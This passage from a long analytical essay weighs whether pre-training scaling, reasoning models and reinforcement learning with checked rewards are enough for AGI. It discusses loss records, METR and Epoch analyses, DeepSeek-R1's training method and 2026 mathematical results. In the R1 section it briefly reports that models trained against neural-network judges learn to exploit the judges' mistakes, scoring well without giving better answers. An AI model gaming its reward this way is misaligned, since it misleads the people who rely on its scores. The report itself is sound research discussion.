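GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on both measures, so a larger pre-training run had worked. But the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored higher still with almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o.

Many people therefore concluded that AGI needed a new concept. If scale brings ever smaller gains and the text is running out, pre-training can't reach AGI by itself. The companies seemed to concede this when they turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of the four capability measures at about the time these models appeared. Anyone who had said in 2023 that pre-training alone would not keep up the pace of progress had a good case.

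The argument was weaker as a prediction about pre-training itself. Loss can stop falling because the scaling law has broken down, because the law holds but the next step up in scale costs too much, or because nobody is taking that step, and these look the same from the outside. Reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models at the time, so a company could sensibly put off a huge pre-training run that would also have worked. Developers were also using better methods to cut costs, and a smaller model that matches an older one's loss is an advance that looks like no progress on a chart of loss against date.

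OpenAI's own loss record, published in November 2026, partly supports both the view that pre-training had plateaued and the view that it had not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that there was little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress on this measure from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same chart as confirmation that pre-training had never plateaued and was merely boring. That seems to overstate the progress made before 2026, when the loss was nearly flat. But Raschka was right that pre-training could still bring improvements, because the loss then fell by more in several months than in the previous three years.

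### Pachocki's account

The record comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's internal code that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these figures are much lower than the ones in the Chinchilla example and are not directly comparable with them.

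A log-perplexity of x means that the probabilities the model assigned to the correct next tokens have a geometric mean of e^(−x).

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

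A rise from 40% to 47% per token compounds over a long text. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability e^150 times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does, or about 10⁶⁵ times. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict, so much of the improvement has to come from tokens that depend on understanding what the program is for.

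In Pachocki's view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that pre-training has already created. Reasoning models are the main example. GPT-4's base model could already make good use of a chain of thought, and OpenAI then developed training methods to bring out that ability. Similarly, abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once the loss fell below 0.8. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, but Pachocki expects more to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

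If this account is right, it strongly supports the claim that known concepts are enough. Researchers could get most of the way to AGI by lowering a single number, without a separate invention for each missing ability. The account also fits the history from GPT-2 to GPT-4 fairly well, but almost everything in AI improved over those years, and the amount of reinforcement learning increased too. Mowshowitz accepts that models got better at mathematics as log-perplexity fell, but doubts this shows that the fall caused the improvement.

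The figures in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, are a more direct challenge. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, more than twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

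Pachocki could reply that o3's abilities were already latent in its base model. That may be true, but the claim is hard to check if the only sign of a latent ability is that later training produces it. A fair test would apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. Pachocki's account would be supported if the gains depended heavily on the starting loss, and weakened if the weak base models caught up. Companies have probably run comparisons like this, but neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has published one.

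Pachocki also names four limits of log-perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances outside pre-training, most notably chains of thought. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the E in the Chinchilla formula. As models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly, although Pachocki expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

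Diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in ability. If the remaining errors are mostly those that only a very capable system could avoid, removing a few of them might improve ability more than all the earlier reductions in loss did. But no known law converts loss into ability, so this is an extrapolation from a handful of models.

### How fast the loss is falling

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, soon analysed the new data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

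At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, it would take about four and a half months. So the next set of abilities that Pachocki expects could arrive in 2027 or not until around 2029, depending on which rate continues.

The steep line is based on only a few models from one year. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times as fast, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even the low end would be surprising under the Chinchilla formula. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a constant proportion each year, so the line should gradually flatten.

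Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December 2026, in reply to Pachocki. It starts with the first Claude model in 2023 and, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, with the November model having a much lower loss than the others. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly so than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measured loss on different data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

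In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers wrote that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, showed no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. They suggested as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of thought. Progress in that skill could have kept test scores rising while the loss was flat, and a slowdown in it could now be hiding some of the benefit of better pre-training. But if loss were as complete a measure of intelligence as Pachocki's account implies, a sevenfold acceleration should have been easier to see in the test results.

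### Why it began to fall faster

The least exciting explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. OpenAI also had a lot of computing power that it had not yet used for pre-training, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

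A rough calculation supports this view. When parameters and data grow together, the Chinchilla constants imply that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.176), where C is the amount of computation. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, GPT-4 was 0.41 above it and the model at 0.76 was 0.26 above it. Closing that gap should take about 13 times as much computation, or equivalently more efficient methods. The factor rises to about 43 with a floor of 0.6, and to about 260 with a floor of 0.67, which is just below the range that Pachocki expects models to reach.

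According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and colleagues separately estimated that better methods cut the computation needed about threefold each year, and estimates from Epoch AI and Amodei are similar. Over the three and a half years after GPT-4, a threefold annual saving compounds to a factor of about 47. Ordinary progress in methods, with perhaps five or six times as much computing power, would therefore account for even the factor of 260. These numbers are only a guide, because the exponent comes from web text and might be quite different for code. But they suggest that the total improvement since GPT-4 is not very unusual, and that its timing needs explaining, since most of it arrived in 2026.

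If OpenAI was catching up, the acceleration is good evidence for the claim with refinements, because pre-training could still produce large gains when many people thought it had run out. But the fast rate should then be temporary, and extrapolating it through 2027 would be a mistake. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation, since its loss had kept falling and it had less catching up to do.

Better algorithms account for some of this progress, and may account for more of it than computing power does. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far less, 机器之心 reports. That is about the scale of the 700-billion-parameter model in the table above, and well below that of the next row. So scale alone does not explain how Anthropic reached the frontier. Its advantage could come from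 refinements, such as cleaner data, a better mixture of text, more efficient architectures or improved ways of adjusting the weights, or from something more basic. We can't tell which from the size of the saving, because many small improvements can save as much computation as one big idea.

AI's own contribution is harder to determine. Pachocki credits automation with only a smaller part of the acceleration, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a very different conclusion about that company. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that new data, hiring or a research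 breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. The estimate also concerns ability at measurable tasks, not pre-training loss. A 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. On the Epoch index, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, which would explain its acceleration without AI assistance.

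Direct tests of AI's ability to improve pre-training were unimpressive as recently as the summer. METR asked six models to beat the record in the nanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and that the other models did worse. The agents had at most $10,000 to spend per run and started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and newer models are stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October agents could complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, but it still describes people as central to the work. AI help therefore looks like at most a contributing cause of the fall in loss that began in February.

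AI agents might speed up the search for refinements, or they might find the missing idea, so their help wouldn't show that the known concepts are enough. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. Such a burst would be a problem for the weakest version of the claim, which relies on extrapolating from current methods.

Some of the acceleration may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI used little test data. The change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have affected the results. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more information and is harder to guess. A model that predicted the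 code equally well would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, a difference larger than two years of progress at the old rate. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, real progress before 2026 was faster than the graph suggests and the acceleration was smaller.

The choice of test data could exaggerate the later fall instead. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and it has strong commercial reasons to train its models on more code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one source of gains. A model trained on a larger share of code would do better on OpenAI's test without becoming more intelligent in general. That might also help explain why the broad indices show no break.

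The acceleration seems unlikely to be purely an artefact, since Anthropic's loss also fell faster on different data. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, and the model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. At least two companies can therefore do much better than GPT-4 did on this test. If the acceleration were mostly an artefact, it would be weak evidence about whether the known concepts are enough, and the argument would have to rest on what the models can do.

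The most likely main explanation seems to be catching up, through both better methods and more computing power. OpenAI says this is what happened, the dates fit, and it requires nothing unusual. But the two years of research could still have included a new basic idea. OpenAI kept its early results on reasoning models private for more than a year, and it has not published the methods behind its 2026 base models. Microsoft's result suggests that no single company has a secret the others can't match, at least down to 0.82. This evidence is limited, though, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and may have learned some of its methods.

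Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That graph would be more useful than another year of loss figures. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, refinements saved a roughly fixed share of computation, whereas the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If the 2026 models fall on a lower line parallel to the old one, OpenAI has probably been refining its existing methods. A steeper line would suggest that it has found something as important as the transformer.

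## Reasoning models: a new concept in 2024, or old ones combined?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, when pre-training seemed to have stalled. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and that o1 solved about 74%, although the two models have the same pre-training loss. It is debatable whether this gain came from a new basic idea or from a combination of old ones.

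### The parts and their dates

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the token's vector passes through each layer once. The model can do a calculation that needs more steps than this by spreading it over many tokens, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out their working, such as the carried digits in a long addition, on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which needed only a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

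Prompting a model to write out its reasoning doesn't change its weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it. STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, trains a model on its own reasoning. The model attempted problems with known answers. When it got one wrong, the team gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it try to write reasoning that led there. They then trained the model on only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on a test of everyday knowledge as a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

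STaR is close to the policy-gradient method that Williams published thirty years earlier. Williams's rule makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. STaR in effect gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no baseline, so the model learns only from its correct answers.

All the main parts had therefore been published by the end of 2022. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the use of automatically checked rewards in language models to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, but OpenAI had convincing private results in 2023. The delay may have been due more to the base models than to a missing idea. This kind of training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds, and according to Pachocki, models began to use a chain of thought productively with GPT-4's base model.

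### Training with checked rewards

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about four months after o1 first appeared. For the simplest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

At each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning first and its final answer second, with markers around each. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded correct results. Answers in the requested format earned a second reward. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge, because models tend to exploit such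 a judge's mistakes during long training runs.

The next step compares the answers to each question with one another. If answer i received the reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, so that only correctness matters. If only the first is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The first answer's advantage is then 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

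| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly penalizes a rare wrong one. If every answer to a question is wrong, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that question.

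Finally, the computer adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

ρ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, which removes the incentive to change a probability too much in one step. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets how large the penalty for this is. Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so mistaken steps in a correct answer get credit too.

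Little of this was new either. The clipping comes from PPO, a 2017 method that normally uses a second network to estimate the baseline. DeepSeek's version replaces that network with the group average, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory and trains more stably.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. That was well above the average human contestant. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and its use of "wait" rose suddenly during training.

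R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example conversations and more rounds of training. To make R1 helpful on questions that no program can mark, DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges. But it used them only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to score well with the judges without giving better answers. Much of a capable person's work is also hard for a program to mark, so this limitation matters for AGI.

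### The jump and the steeper line

The Epoch AI report that found faster progress on three of four measures also compared several ways of describing the change. The best was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index and other models gain 6. When the first versions of o1 came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

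The individual scores in that update show the jump at three companies.

| Company | Earlier model | Score | First reasoning model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 129.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 141.8 | 7.5 |

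In four months or less, each company made about as much progress as a year would have brought at the old rate. DeepSeek's gain is the easiest to attribute to the new training, because V3 and R1 share a base model and came out 25 days apart.

The steeper line is harder to explain. Epoch AI's scores roughly fit nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different dates. OpenAI gained about 14 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, far more than between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic gained only about 9 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's score therefore jumped when it introduced a reasoning model, but its faster pace began at least seven months later.

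If reasoning alone caused the faster pace, the jump and the speed-up should have coincided at Anthropic too. nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, would account for the gap. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to make six months of progress in two, the writer Benjamin Todd considered other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought the most likely were chance, catching up and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos's price suggested that it was about five times larger than its predecessor, so some of the later speed-up may have come from pre-training.

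Progress also sped up on METR's measure of the length of the tasks that models can complete, but this speed-up may have begun before o1. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, gives a median estimate of late April 2024 for the start, with 95% of the estimates before the middle of May. That is about four months before o1, so several models without a long chain of thought would belong to the faster trend. This estimate depends on a small number of models and might shift with a different statistical method. Still, Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on each answer.

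The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives the model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The companies may not have trained for these conditions, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and might also have missed a change. So the trend break may be partly specific to skills that the companies could train by rewarding answers a program had checked.

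Some people also expected the faster pace to be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, describes large-scale reinforcement learning as a newly discovered paradigm that raised capabilities using a fraction of the total training compute. It gives 2026 or 2027 as a best guess for when progress would slow. By June 2026, progress had not slowed on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Fable 5 scored slightly above the trend line.

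### Does the training add ability?

If pre-training creates the ability to reason, as Pachocki believes, a base model should have it before any reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this ability by giving the base model the same question up to 1,024 times.

Their measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the trained model should solve questions that the base model misses no matter how many attempts it gets. If the training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model as k grows.

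The team tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did clearly better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
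|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy rose about fourfold on the training problems, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. On the 2024 AIME, a trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more.

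Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model also loses some of the rarer ones. They contrast it with distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model they tested beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it seems to have learned something new. The base models already showed some of the reflective behaviour that had seemed striking in R1-Zero.

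Pre-training seems to both make reinforcement learning possible for reasoning models and limit it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, started from random play and discovered its own strategies, but the number of possible texts is far too large for a language model to do the same. It needs pre-training to produce anything worth rewarding. After that, nearly all its attempts resemble what it learned in pre-training, and those that don't are usually nonsense and get no reward.

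These experiments were small, though, and the training was repetitive. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times. After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model was increasingly learning those particular training problems. That may explain some of the later losses at 256 attempts, but not the lack of any gain by step 150, when the model was still improving almost equally on both sets.

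Another objection is that, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. On this stricter measure, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. Lucky guesses matter in mathematics, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by chance. They also read the solutions to the hardest questions in one set and found that the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it solved.

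Changing the training gives more direct evidence of new ability. In 2025, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that much longer training on a wider range of problems let a small model solve some puzzles that it never solved before this training, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to stop short of this. A model could learn the most from problems just beyond its reach, but if all its answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems that brings some of the hard ones within reach. When both models had the same large number of attempts, the one trained this way could solve problems that the base model could not.

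Reinforcement learning can add ability, but the simple recipe of early 2025 mostly made existing ability more reliable. It is unclear how far this holds for frontier models, because their developers use far more training and don't publish comparisons with the base models. *Thinking Sparks!* cites further evidence that the training mostly activates or rearranges what is already in the base model.

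The distinction may also matter less in practice than it first appears. The base model in the table could solve 69% of new problems with 256 attempts, but somebody would have to find the correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Reliability matters even more for long tasks. A model that can do each step, but gets it right only half the time, will complete 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time.

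### Longer thinking

The gains might also come mainly from spending more computation on each answer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) tried to separate this effect from the direct effect of training. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, so Ord estimated what it would score using only as many tokens as the older model. Ord counted any advantage at that length as a direct gain from training, and the rest as a gain from longer thinking.

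| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the chains of thought were up to 30 times as long. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. If each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tokens again, this kind of progress soon becomes too expensive.

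The split is useful for understanding costs, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributed only a small share of the gain. As Ord says, the training also taught the model to make good use of the extra tokens, so the older model could not have gained the same 28 points just by writing more. Ord's figures also come from one pair of models, and Anthropic may have made other changes between them.

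Ryan Greenblatt replied to the wider argument in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Greenblatt points out that models now use more computation partly because they do bigger jobs. Suppose one model does an hour of human work for 1% of what a person would charge, and its successor does ten hours of work, also for 1%. The successor spends ten times as much per task, but it is no less competitive with people. Greenblatt would worry only if the cost rose as a share of the human cost, since that can't continue for long. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on such a rise, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs that illustrate the argument use invented data.

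Greenblatt and Ord are partly discussing different things. Ord's tests use the same questions for both models, so the extra tokens there did improve the answers on tasks of the same size. Greenblatt's point applies better to the progress that followed, as models took on longer projects. One could settle that part by checking whether the cost of a task has grown faster than the human time it replaces.

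The costs that Ord measured may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, for example because smaller models can learn from the reasoning of larger ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that longer thinking helps only up to a point, with scores leveling off beyond a certain number of tokens for models of every period it examined. Models with more training compute score higher at any length, and a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much computation per answer to match the same score. Longer thinking therefore helps to explain the jump in 2024, but it could not have sustained two years of faster progress without better training.

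### New idea or recombination?

The best argument for calling reasoning models a recombination is that all their parts are older than o1. But the same was true of the transformer, which combined existing components such as attention and feed-forward layers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists both the move from LSTMs to transformers and the first reasoning models as examples of better software. If having old parts disqualifies reasoning models as a new concept, it probably disqualifies the transformer too, which would mean the field has had hardly any new concepts for decades.

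A more useful question seems to be whether developers could have built today's frontier models without the idea. They probably could not have built them without reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, since o1 and o3 outscored GPT-4.5 even though GPT-4.5 had a larger pre-training run. By that test, reasoning is a fundamental concept, though it depends heavily on pre-training. This conclusion would be weaker if a much better base model could reason equally well without the extra training.

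If reasoning counts as a new concept, people were still finding fundamental concepts in 2024, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring the list of them complete now. If it counts as a recombination, the known concepts could do more than most people had realised, which supports the claim that they are enough with refinements. But in that case a recombination can change the trend, so extrapolation isn't safe even when there is no new fundamental concept. Extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a best score of about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, which the old trend would not have reached for almost three more years.

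## Mathematics and paid work in 2026: how far the known ingredients have reached

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best where a program can check the answer, and mathematics is the clearest case. In 2026 language models went from winning medals in high-school contests to solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They were much less dependable at ordinary paid work. The mathematical results count against the view that these models can only imitate their training text, but their record in paid work weakens the argument that only scale and refinement separate them from AGI.

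### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Gary Marcus, a long-time sceptic, argued in 2022 that scaling was not a law of the universe and would not solve AI's core problems, R&D World reports, and in October 2025 he told an audience at the Royal Society in London that large language models are "deeply flawed imitators". Sceptics often pointed to elementary failures. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

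People who followed the subject closely were also too cautious about what AI could do. In January 2026, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to describe the hardest problem that AI could solve. Litt said the International Mathematical Olympiad was a good baseline, although AI had already helped with a few open problems. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

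Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and published on 20 November. The hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that helps to count prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. It came much earlier than expected. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

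Tao had said in March that the problem would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, sounds like a new connection. Alpöge had two ideas from a simpler setting and worked out where to apply them. The known proof of an easier version of the hypothesis relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

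So the claim that language models cannot discover anything new is wrong. Marcus's argument about scaling is less clearly wrong, because the models that made discoveries also had reinforcement learning and tools. Litt thought AI's mathematical abilities might stay uneven for a long time, and so far they have. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in the autumn, and the model made significant progress on only 9% of them.

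### How 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed.

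In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down even though the outside force is smooth. OpenAI's agents solved C and D.

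A blow-up is easy to produce if the force f doesn't have to be smooth. One can choose a velocity that grows without limit, put it into the equation and solve for f, but f will then usually grow without limit too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the enormous terms cancel and leave a force that stays smooth. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

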